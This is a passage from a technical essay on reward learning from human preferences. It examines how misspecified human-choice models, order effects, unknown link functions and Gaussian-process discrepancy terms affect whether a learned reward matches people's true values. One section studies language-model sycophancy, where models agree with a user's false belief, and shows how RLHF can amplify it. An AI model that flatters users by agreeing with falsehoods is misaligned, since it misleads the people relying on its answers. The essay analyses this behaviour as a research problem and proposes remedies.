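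The optimal model assumes that people always act optimally, so the algorithm interprets any deviation as a different goal. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but it can still infer the wrong reward. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes the best one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Fitting the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the other two routes equal rewards, each log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 below that of the best route. The fitted reward identifies the best route correctly, but if that route closes, it gives no reason to choose the route worth 1 over the route worth 0.

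None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment, even under the weaker standard. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or stop on the way, and the algorithm uses a γ of 0.9. Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 from the reward for continuing changes nothing under that γ, because the later amount counts as 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the traveller's real γ is 0.8, the later amount counts as 80, and the detour becomes 10 units more attractive. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two rewards, although this traveller's best route may differ between them. A smaller error in γ has the same effect with larger amounts. If the real γ is 0.899, adding 9,000 and subtracting 10,000 also makes the detour 10 units more attractive.

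*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Any error in the discount factor γ or in the description of the environment, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the learned reward and the true one is below 0.5.

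Small deviations in behaviour can be even worse. Somebody who values A above B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 under such deviations. Excluding small rewards does not help, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out.

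Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the reward error shrinks as the error in γ does. They assumed that the data identify a single reward, and in an experiment that estimates only one number, large amounts cannot cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate consider every reward function and report the worst case. They note that restricting the permitted rewards might remove their counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still permitted. A neural reward model can vary in far more ways than a single number, but ordinary training doesn't search for the worst case, so the model's errors probably lie between the two results.

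### Options the person never considered

A human model also includes an assumption about which options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger bag infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

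Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with lava, using 24 cases for each type of error. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did, but the averages varied much more. If the best option was in both the real and the assumed set, the average regret was 0.04 when the assumed set was too small and −0.04 when it was too large. The two averages are opposite because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. They proved that the expected regret is zero whenever the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

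The errors did more harm when the person had never considered the best option. Average regret was 0.23 when the assumed set contained all of the person's real options plus some extra ones. It was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the assumed set and the person's real set each contained options that the other lacked. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the assumed set, and the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

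Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming the human had too many options rather than too few. This does not always help. The robot in the peanut example assumed too many, and the shopper's only real option was the worst one in the robot's set.

### A bias that the model fits perfectly

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Labellers can cause this by favouring agreement. For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 more than an agreeable but false one, but labellers add 1.5 for agreement. The log-odds of choosing the false answer are then 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these choices exactly by giving the false answer a reward 0.5 higher, so the learned reward includes the whole bias.

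Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case by averaging, for a given request, the log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive. They can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 per cent in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.28, and the reward favours correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately, the reward still favours agreement as long as the average log-odds are large enough compared with the model's error.

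Training on the reward then strengthens the bias. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues study, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(k · reward), where k is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. After training with k = 2, it agrees 54 per cent of the time.

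To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The experiment does not show that labellers caused the tilt, since the two sets of responses may also differ in tone or style.

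Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The designer needs a reliable detector of such agreement to apply the penalty, and so has to know beforehand what form the bias takes.

### An error that more comparisons leave in place

Sometimes the labeller's judgment depends on something the algorithm cannot observe, such as what a user meant. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an algorithm that estimates this hidden state from the interaction history. The algorithm calculates this estimate, called a belief, with an imperfect model of how the hidden state changes. The labellers themselves follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

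Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the reward has three parts. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the second comes from an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. The third depends on the error in the beliefs. More comparisons do not reduce this third part, but a better model of the hidden state does, and that requires more records of interactions or a better way of inferring the state. Errors in the beliefs could also accumulate during a long interaction, but Zolnouri and Cayci give conditions under which they stay bounded.

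A small example shows that the error can persist, which an upper bound alone does not prove. Suppose a feature of the hidden state differs by 1 between two responses and has a true weight of 1, so the log-odds are 1. The algorithm gives the right state a probability of only 80 per cent for each response, so it calculates the difference as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It then needs a weight of 1.67 to explain the same choices, and more comparisons would not correct this. If the reward has a second feature that the algorithm observes exactly, the first feature's weight is two-thirds too high relative to the second's.

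### Which errors are harmless

Premise 1 holds for many errors, but not all. If the real β is the same everywhere, assuming the wrong value is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But a β that varies can distort the relative weights in the reward. Suppose a cyclist cares equally about a minute of travel and a metre of climb, but chooses carefully on weekdays, with β = 2, and carelessly at weekends, with β = 1. If the weekday routes differ only in time and the weekend routes only in climb, fitting a model with a constant β gives a minute of travel twice the weight of a metre of climb.

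If labellers carelessly click the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, a true reward difference of 1 is estimated as 0.78 and a difference of 3 as 1.83. The responses stay in the same order, so these mistakes are mostly harmless if the designer only needs to know which response is better. But strong preferences shrink more than weak ones, which distorts any reward used to weigh one consideration against another.

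The most damaging errors depend on something the reward can represent. A reward model can score agreement and length directly because they are properties of the response, unlike its position on the screen. If labellers add 0.5 to whichever response appears first, a true difference of 1 comes out as 0.94 when the order is random and as 1.5 when the better response always appears first.

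## Where a discrepancy term can go in a model of human choices

Premise 2 is that some function δ, added to the human model, can reproduce people's departures from it while the reward keeps its true value. The Kennedy-O'Hagan equation adds δ to the model's output. A choice model's output is a probability, and adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.95 gives an impossible 1.05. Log-odds can take any value, so an error can be added to them without this problem. The term can also go deeper inside the model, closer to where the error arises. The table compares four placements. Its formulas omit the request, though every term may also depend on it.

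| Placement | Log-odds of choosing A over B | What the term depends on | An error it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each response | (r(A) + d(A)) − (r(B) + d(B)) | One response | Labellers favour agreement or length |
| Log-odds of the pair | r(A) − r(B) + δ(A, B) | Both responses together | Labellers apply different criteria to different pairs |
| Link between reward and choice | g + δ(g), where g = r(A) − r(B) | The size of the reward difference | Labellers sometimes click the wrong button |
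| Beliefs or planning | V(A) − V(B), where V combines the reward with corrected beliefs or plans | The situation as the person sees it | Somebody thinks that a closed cafe is open |

Premise 2 is almost automatically true when the discrepancy term δ(A, B) is added to the log-odds of choosing A over B. Let L(A, B) be the log-odds with which labellers actually choose A over B, and let r* be the true reward. Setting δ(A, B) = L(A, B) − (r*(A) − r*(B)) reproduces every choice probability, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1. The same construction works for any other reward, so an unrestricted δ makes the choices compatible with every reward. The term can therefore help only if something restricts it.

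### Discrepancies between texts

At Tomsk-7, the input to δ was a location on the ground, so it was clear what it meant for two inputs to be close. Texts have no such natural distance. A designer can describe each response by a few measured features, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user, and make δ a function of those. This works only for errors the designer has thought of. The alternative is an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The kernel then uses the distances between embeddings.

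Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, describe a kernel for pairs. If k(A, C) is the correlation between responses A and C, the covariance between the values for the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) is

k(A, C) · k(B, D) − k(A, D) · k(B, C)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, because the log-odds of B over A are minus those of A over B. The variance for a single pair is 1 − k(A, B)², so two near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9 get a prior standard deviation of 0.44, while two very different responses get one close to 1. Chau and colleagues proved that, with a suitable k, this kernel can approximate any bounded, continuous function that approaches zero at infinity and changes sign when the two items are swapped.

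They tested the kernel on 1,025 computer science papers by predicting which of two papers cited the other. They represented each paper by 128 numbers averaged from the word embeddings of its title and abstract. The pair kernel was right 74 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for a Gaussian process that gives each paper a single score. On 104 contests between male chameleons, described by their physical measurements, the figures were 78 and 51 per cent. The results show that a pair term can be learned from modest amounts of data, including data about texts, although citations and fights aren't preferences.

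An embedding also limits what δ can express. If it places a sentence and its negation close together, a smooth δ will have nearly the same value for both, even when labellers judge them differently. A neural reward model usually computes its score from the same kind of embedding, so it can capture any property of a single response that δ can. The simple machine's model, by contrast, could fit only the part of the friction that resembled a change of slope.

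### Scores and cycles

How much of a pairwise error can the reward absorb? Suppose that labellers have compared every pair among n responses, often enough to determine all the log-odds L(i, j). The scores s that come closest to these log-odds minimise the sum of (L(i, j) − s(i) + s(j))² over all pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives

Σⱼ (L(i, j) − s(i) + s(j)) = 0

If the scores are set by convention to add up to zero, this simplifies to s(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(i, j). Each response's score is then its average log-odds against all n responses, counting a 0 for the comparison with itself. The remainder is c(i, j) = L(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)), which adds up to zero over j for each response i. For any scores t, the sum of c(i, j)(t(i) − t(j)) over all pairs is therefore also zero. This means the remainder is orthogonal to every set of score differences, so the split is unique.

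If the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C, the scores are (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. These scores predict log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the remainders are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The remainders form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, because A against B, B against C and C against A each do 0.5 better than the scores predict.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed this decomposition for rankings and listed log-odds among the data it can take. They check the ranking by the size of the cyclic remainder, since a large remainder means that no single ranking describes the data well. Summing L around a triangle also gives the remainder directly. In this example, L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the remainder on each side is a third of that, or 0.5.

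Bradley-Terry can reproduce any set of score differences, so only the cyclic part causes misfit. With win-loss data, maximum likelihood does not give exactly the same scores as least squares. In the earlier example where all three log-odds were 1, the gap between neighbours is 0.667 under least squares and 0.685 under maximum likelihood. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, attribute this difference to the nonlinear function that converts log-odds to probabilities.

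In the earlier example, the true log-odds for A over C were 2, so labellers were off by −1 on that pair alone. The decomposition splits this error into a change of −1/3 in A's score, a change of +1/3 in C's, and a cycle of 1/3. The scores absorb two-thirds of the error's squared size. With n responses, they absorb 2/n of the squared size of an error on a single pair, so with ten responses four-fifths of it would be visible as cycles.

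Preference data for language models often contain only two responses per request. Two responses can't form a loop of comparisons, and some score difference will match any log-odds between them. A misfit can appear only when the reward network fails to reproduce these score differences for many requests at once, which depends on how flexible the network is.

When a remainder appears, it need not be an error. Jiang and colleagues point out that one person who judges by several criteria can have cyclic preferences, and so can a majority whose members each have a consistent ranking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, treat the cycles as part of what people want. Their reward model computes a score r and a vector v from the same embedding of each response. In its basic form, the log-odds that A is preferred to B are r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀWv(B), where the matrix W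 makes the last term change sign when A and B swap. The extra term raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 1.23 per cent with the small model Gemma-2B-it. Huang and colleagues train a language model on both terms, whereas the proposal would discard the extra one.

The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors v average to zero. Otherwise, averaging the term over all opponents B gives a score that differs from one A to another. Huang and colleagues give every vector the same length, which does not guarantee an average of zero.

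Okahara and colleagues come closer to a Kennedy-O'Hagan treatment. They estimate scores and cycles together, with a prior that pulls small cycles towards zero but changes large ones little. In simulations, the method recovered each part, and its intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. They applied it to dominance contests between animals. In their model, the scores include everything except cycles and the effects of the pair's measured features, so a bias towards one item would remain in its score.

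### An error that leaves no trace

Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and labellers add a bias of 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. They then choose according to the totals, which are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The first two add up to the third, so Bradley-Terry fits the choices perfectly, but it estimates A's reward as 1 higher than B's when their true rewards are equal.

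A term d on each response's score can represent this bias exactly, so premise 2 holds. But rewards of (2, 1, 0) with no bias give the same probabilities, as do rewards of (0, 0, 0) with a bias of (2, 1, 0). More comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, so a prior or some other source of information has to determine how the total is divided between reward and bias. Moving the term to the log-odds of each pair doesn't help. The bias is then 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for the three pairs. These values have no cyclic part, so if δ could contain only cycles, it would be zero and the whole bias would stay in the reward.

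### Presentation order

Comparisons can reveal an error if it depends on something that varies while the responses stay the same. Suppose labellers see A and B side by side in both orders. When A comes first, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.2. When B comes first, the log-odds of choosing B are −0.4. Let g be the real preference for A and b the advantage of coming first. Then

1.2 = g + b and −0.4 = −g + b

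Adding the equations gives b = 0.4, and subtracting them gives g = 0.8. A wins 76.9 per cent of the time when it comes first and 59.9 per cent when it comes second.

The separation works because the reward depends only on the text, not on which text came first. It also requires comparisons in both orders. If A always came first, the data would supply only the first equation, and a reward difference of 1.2 would fit. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, treats order as a measured feature of each comparison, so whether the order effect can be identified depends on how the designer arranged the comparisons.

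The calculation also assumes that coming first helps both responses equally. If it helped A by 0.6 and B by 0.2, the same data would imply a preference of only 0.6. Both versions fit the data exactly, because two log-odds cannot determine three unknowns (the preference and the two order effects).

Davidson and Beaver proposed a term like b in 1977, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses it. People compared chatbot answers that had an advertisement inserted at one of four positions, and the model multiplies the strength of the first answer shown by exp(δ), which adds δ to its log-odds. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) let the order effect vary with the request in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They average the log-odds of A over B across the two orders, here (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8, and then find the least-squares scores, which also removes any cycles.

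Across the runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined, the order alone determined between 8 and 84 per cent of an AI judge's choices, with a median of 40 per cent.

### An unknown link

The link is the function that converts a reward difference into a choice probability. Bradley-Terry assumes it is σ. A discrepancy in the link depends only on the reward difference g, so the choice of embedding does not matter. For the labellers who click the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, the discrepancy is −0.22 at g = 1 and −1.17 at g = 3.

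Such an error can look like cyclic preferences. If the true differences are 1, 1 and 2, these labellers produce log-odds of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The last is 0.14 less than the sum of the other two, even though nobody's preferences are cyclic. A misfit on a triangle therefore shows that Bradley-Terry is wrong, but not where to put the discrepancy term to correct it.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the link never makes the higher-reward response less likely to win as the reward difference grows. One of its methods computes the reward differences implied by a candidate language model, sorts the comparisons by those differences and fits a non-decreasing curve to the choices. It then adjusts the language model and repeats. Another method averages the choices at similar reward differences instead of fitting that curve.

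Even when the link is unknown, the data determine the order of the reward differences, and the requirement that these differences add up narrows the reward further. Suppose a second reward function fits the data equally well under some other link. Each of its differences must then be an increasing function m of the true one. Under both rewards, the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the differences vary widely enough, the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. The reward is then identifiable up to its scale and a constant for each request. Kallus wants to find the language model with the highest reward within a fixed distance of a starting model, and neither the scale nor the constants affect which model that is.

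This argument works only if a request has at least three possible responses and choices vary with the reward difference. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from contests where a measured advantage, such as playing at home, adds to the difference in merit. If the advantage is always above 2 or below −2, and the noise lies between −1 and 1, the side with the advantage always wins, so the difference in merit could be anything between 0 and 1.

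Kallus tested his methods on simulated preferences with a link that mixes two shifted logistic curves. At the largest shift, the option with the higher reward wins 56 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 94 per cent when they differ by 2. Under Bradley-Terry, those rates would imply that the second difference is more than eleven times the first, when it is only twice as large. Policies trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that assumes Bradley-Terry, earned less reward as the shift grew. The local-average method did best at every shift. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which used a reward model in place of the true reward, showed a similar but noisier pattern.

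These methods protect the reward from a wrong noise distribution, but not from a bias towards some kinds of response. They use the same link for all pairs, so the learned reward includes any liking labellers have for agreement. Kallus also considers links that differ from pair to pair, requiring only that the better response wins more than half the time. A sycophantic labeller violates even that requirement. When it does hold, the data can be used to learn which response is better but little about how much better, and Kallus doubts that anything much more complex than a linear reward would be identifiable.

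### Errors in beliefs and plans

In the cafe example, the person had a wrong belief, but their reward and choice rule were fine. Suppose the reward is 3 for the drink and −1 for the walk, and the person thinks the cafe is open with probability 0.9. The log-odds of going are 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. A model of the person that assumes they know the cafe is closed gives −1. A discrepancy term on the log-odds would have to be 2.7 for this person, but only 0.9 for someone whose reward for the drink is 1. A correction to the believed probability is 0.9 for both, so it can be reused for people with other rewards.

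Engineers call a discrepancy term placed inside a model an embedded correction. In *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the additive Kennedy-O'Hagan term, whose corrected predictions may violate the physical laws in the model. They put a Gaussian process inside the component known to be approximate, so the rest of the model still constrains the predictions. A complex model usually can't be run backwards from its output to the faulty component, so they write the Gaussian process as a weighted sum of fixed functions and estimate the weights together with the model's parameters.

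Embedding does not remove the ambiguity between parameters and discrepancy, as Kuppa and colleagues stress. In the cafe example, the choices depend on the product of the believed probability and the value of the drink, which is 2.7. A probability of 0.5 and a value of 5.4 would fit equally well. If the person sometimes sees an "open" sign before setting out, the belief on those days is 1 and the log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2, so choices on those days reveal the value of the drink.

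The placement also affects what the model predicts in new conditions. In the earlier sycophancy example, labellers who liked agreement favoured a false answer with log-odds of 0.5. Other labellers might not care about agreement but think the false claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. If a true answer is worth 1 more than a false one, their log-odds are also 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the original comparisons fit both explanations perfectly. If both groups could look up the facts, the first would still favour the false answer by 0.5, but the second would favour the correct one by 1.

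Some models of human choices already include a correction of a fixed form. For example, Steinhardt and Evans added hyperbolic discounting to their model of Alice, with a single unknown parameter k. A Gaussian process would allow errors of unknown form, but it would also add more ways to fit a choice without changing the reward.

### A discrepancy fitted to human gambles

Nioche, Tanskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformed Gaussian Processes for Characterizing a Model’s Discrepancy*, fitted a Gaussian process discrepancy to data from 125 people who each made 325 choices between two lotteries. In the base model, a payoff x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, has utility x^α. If α = 0.5, a sure payoff of 0.25 has the same expected utility as a 50% chance of 1. The log-odds of choosing a lottery are β times the difference between its expected utility and the other lottery's.

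Nioche and colleagues apply the discrepancy to the utility curve. They convert each utility to log-odds, add a Gaussian process and convert back, so the corrected utility stays between 0 and 1. They adjust the prior so that the corrected curve equals the original on average. For each person, they report the average distance between the two curves and the average width of the 95 per cent interval around the corrected one.

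The conversion made a difference in tests on simulated people. When the base model was right, the converted version estimated a discrepancy of 0.003, with an interval width of 0.017. Adding the Gaussian process directly to the utility gave an estimate of 0.158, with an interval width of 0.778, probably because adding a constant to every utility changes no choice, so the data cannot determine the curve's height. When the base model wrongly assumed α = 1, the converted version came within 0.059 of the true curve, with an interval width of 0.119. The direct version came closer, within 0.020, but its interval covered most of the possible range.

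Discrepancies were mostly small among the real people. One person's was below 0.001 and another's was 0.295. For a third, the interval was 0.895 wide, so the method could not determine how the model was wrong. Nioche and colleagues propose using the results to decide whose α a researcher can safely interpret as an attitude to risk.

Nioche and colleagues estimate α and β first, then fit the discrepancy with both held fixed. Estimating everything together would let the discrepancy compensate for bad parameter values, as in the simple machine, and they argue that the kind of prior knowledge that helped there is very rarely available. Fitting in this order is a drawback for the proposal, because α has already been adjusted to account for whatever it can before δ is added.

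A small discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that α is right. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount but treats a probability p as if it were p² is indifferent between a certain x and a chance p of winning 1 when x = p². So is someone who judges probabilities correctly and has α = 0.5. The two always favour the same option in choices of this kind, so a researcher fitting the model could mistake the first person's distorted probabilities for an attitude to risk.

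### Direct attempts

There seem to be very few direct attempts, if any, to use a Kennedy-O'Hagan term in reward learning. Nioche and colleagues come closest in method, but they add the term to the utility curve, which represents what the person values, and don't correct the rule that turns utility into choices. They aim to diagnose a model and don't train a system on the result.

Gaussian processes are already used in reward learning, but usually as a prior on the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) uses a mean-zero prior of this kind to learn from demonstrations, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) uses one to learn from comparisons. The 2020 paper models human choices as a fixed rule with normal noise. Making the reward flexible does not correct the human model, and a flexible reward can absorb more of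 that model's errors than a rigid one.

Corrections to the choice model are also common, but each covers a particular kind of error, such as an order effect, a cycle or a wrong link function. For AI judges, the closest work is *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (2026), which models human ratings and a biased predictor's ratings jointly, so it needs some human ratings to correct the predictor.

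## Why the data do not separate reward from discrepancy

The data do not guarantee premise 3, that the fit puts people's errors in δ and their values in the reward. If δ on the log-odds is unrestricted, the choices are compatible with every reward. This remains true if δ is restricted to one score per response, as the example with total scores of 2, 1 and 0 showed. The likelihood is the same however the total is split between reward and δ, so the estimated reward depends on the priors.

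Statisticians raised the problem in the discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's original paper, according to Marmin and Filippone's *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018).

### How the prior divides the scores

Suppose labellers choose by a total score s = r + d, where r is a response's reward and d is their bias towards it. The analyst gives r a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and covariance 4k, and d an independent one with covariance k. The two priors differ only in scale, with a standard deviation of 2 for rewards and 1 for biases.

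Let u = r − 0.8s. Because s = r + d, this equals 0.2r − 0.8d, and its covariance with the total is

Cov(u, s) = 0.2 · 4k − 0.8 · k = 0

Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so even perfect knowledge of s gives no information about u. The choices depend only on s. For any set of choices, therefore,

E[r | choices] = 0.8 · E[s | choices]

Var[r | choices] = 0.8k + 0.64 · Var[s | choices]

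The reward's share of every estimated score difference is 80 per cent, however many comparisons there are. More comparisons shrink the second part of the variance towards zero but leave the first part, 0.8k, unchanged. With prior variances a and b in place of 4 and 1, the reward's share is a/(a + b) and the remaining variance is abk/(a + b).

If two responses are uncorrelated under k, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 2.83 before any data are observed. Unlimited comparisons reduce it to 1.26. If the total scores then differ by 1, the estimated reward difference is 0.8, and the response with the lower total still has a 26 per cent probability of having the higher reward.

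In the three-response example, the totals of 2, 1 and 0 give estimated reward differences of 0.8 between A and B and 0.8 between B and C. The true differences were 0 and 0.5. The correction shrinks both differences by a fifth and leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. In the idealised form of training that multiplies each response's probability by exp(k · reward), where k is now the strength of optimisation, training on the corrected reward with k = 2 has the same effect as leaving out δ and training with k = 1.6.

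The analyst also cannot learn the two variances from the choices. If the reward has variance 4 and the discrepancy has variance 1, s has covariance 5k. Swapping the two variances gives the same covariance. Both priors therefore assign the same probability to every possible data set, but the reward's share is 80 per cent under the first and 20 per cent under the second.

Calibration has the same difficulty. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, warn that in the standard Kennedy-O'Hagan framework the prior on the discrepancy can keep affecting the posterior for the parameters no matter how much data an analyst collects.

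### When the kernels differ

An analyst who believes that values and errors vary in different ways can give them different kernels. The formula a/(a + b) then applies separately to each pattern of scores, where a and b are the pattern's prior variances under the value kernel and the error kernel.

Suppose a request has 100 responses, 50 that agree with the user's false belief and 50 that correct it. The prior variances are still 4 for the reward and 1 for the bias, and responses in different groups are uncorrelated. The table shows the reward's share of the gap between the two group averages, and its share of the differences within a group, as the correlation between responses in the same group varies.

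| Correlation within a group | Reward's share of the gap between groups | Reward's share of differences within a group |
|---|---|---|
| The same for reward and bias | 80% | 80% |
| Reward 0.9, bias 0.1 | 97% | 31% |
| Reward 0.1, bias 0.9 | 34% | 97% |

Sycophancy is a broad error, but the prior in the second row, which may look like the natural choice, treats values as broad and errors as erratic. If labellers like agreement, this prior therefore assigns 97 per cent of the resulting gap to the reward, and it attributes most of the finer distinctions between two correcting answers to bias. The prior in the third row removes about two-thirds of the gap, but it would remove just as much if agreeing responses really were better.

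When the reward and the bias have different kernels, the choices can inform their variances. Under the assumptions of the second row, large differences within the groups would be evidence that the bias has a large variance. This inference depends on the kernels being right, and some uncertainty remains about whether a pattern comes from the reward or the bias if both priors allow it. There is no such uncertainty when one prior rules the pattern out, as with the effect of presentation order, since the reward could not depend on which response came first.

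### Where the Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate converges

In calibration, the counterpart of the reward is θ, a short list of parameters rather than a function with a Gaussian process prior of its own. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, worked out where the estimate of θ then goes. They simplified the method by assuming exact measurements, a fast computer model and a known kernel, and they replaced the Bayesian analysis with maximum likelihood. For each θ, let ε be the list of residuals, the measurements minus the model's outputs. The estimate is the θ with the lowest score

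εᵀΦ⁻¹ε

where Φ is the matrix of the kernel's correlations between the observed inputs. Tuo and Wu proved that, as the observations fill the region, the estimate converges to the θ whose residual function has the smallest norm under the kernel. This norm is large for functions that are big, and also for functions that oscillate more than the kernel makes likely. The more familiar L2 error, the square root of the integral of the squared residual, depends on size alone.

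The two measures can rank computer codes very differently. Tuo and Wu compared three codes on inputs from −1 to 1, using the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and 11 evenly spaced observations. The first code's residual is a broad hump with an L2 error of √20, or about 4.5. The second code's residual has the same L2 error but changes sign once. The third's is sin 2πx, with an L2 error of only 1. Their scores are 12.6, 57.9 and 17,979, respectively. The method chooses the first code because it has the lowest score, even though its error is larger than the third's at every input.

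Two neighbouring observations, 0.2 apart, show why. The kernel gives them a correlation of 0.96, so residuals of 3 and 3 score 9.2, while residuals of 1 and −1 score 51. If the discrepancy has a prior standard deviation of 1, the change between these two inputs has a standard deviation of 0.28. A change of 2 is therefore about seven standard deviations from the prior mean of zero, whereas a constant error of 3 is about three. The sine swings up and down twice across the region, and each swing adds to its score.

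Estimating the length scale from the same data did not change the choice. Among the length scales Tuo and Wu tried, the likelihood was highest for the first code at the longest one.

If the analyst instead fixes the standard deviation of the discrepancy in advance, the data may not identify a single θ. With a standard deviation of 5, the first code's likelihood is only 2.5 times the second's, though the third code is still practically excluded. As observations accumulate, the scores approach fixed limits, so the ratio of the first two likelihoods does too.

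Tuo and Wu call the first code a wrong choice because they define the right θ as the one with the smallest L2 error, a definition they adopt because the data do not identify the true θ. This θ is no safer a target when the parameter is physical. In the simple machine, with observations spread evenly between 0.1 and 4, it gives an efficiency of 0.565, while the true value is 0.65. The theorem matters for the proposal because it shows that the kernel determines which θ is chosen. In the same way, a reward that requires labellers to have a large, smooth bias can be chosen over one that requires only small, irregular errors.

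Tuo and Wu grant that the method can still predict well, since a broad hump is easier to learn from a few observations than an oscillating curve. A more serious limitation is that their theorem assumes exact measurements, and they suspected it would fail with noise. Tuo, Wang and Wu (2020) later extended the theorem to noisy measurements in *On the Improved Rates of Convergence for Matérn-type Kernel Ridge Regression*. The estimate still converges to the θ that minimises the residual's norm under the kernel, provided the kernel is known, the inputs are well spread and the residual is smooth enough.

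### More labellers and longer records

Disagreements between annotators can show how their biases differ, but not what the average bias is. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation by giving each annotator a bias towards responses with some declared attribute, such as greater length or Markdown formatting. It proves that the votes determine the differences between these biases, as long as overlapping sets of annotators compared responses with and without the attribute. If three annotators have biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the votes show that each is 0.5 above the last, but biases of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 fit equally well if the attribute itself is worth 1 more.

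Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators with planted biases. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the probability of the favoured attribute from about a half to 0.96, and their method removed between 81 and 95 per cent of this shift. It did so by keeping the attribute at the rate found in the reference model from which training started, a choice they call normative. But the annotators could have cast the same votes if the attribute had deserved a higher reward, and the method would then have removed a real preference.

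Watching one person for longer may not help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeded and updates their beliefs. An observer sees the picks but not the outcomes. Suppose two options succeed 60 and 20 per cent of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 80 and 60 per cent. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options really succeed at those rates, would make any sequence of picks with the same probability, so a longer record does not change the observer's odds that the user is biased.

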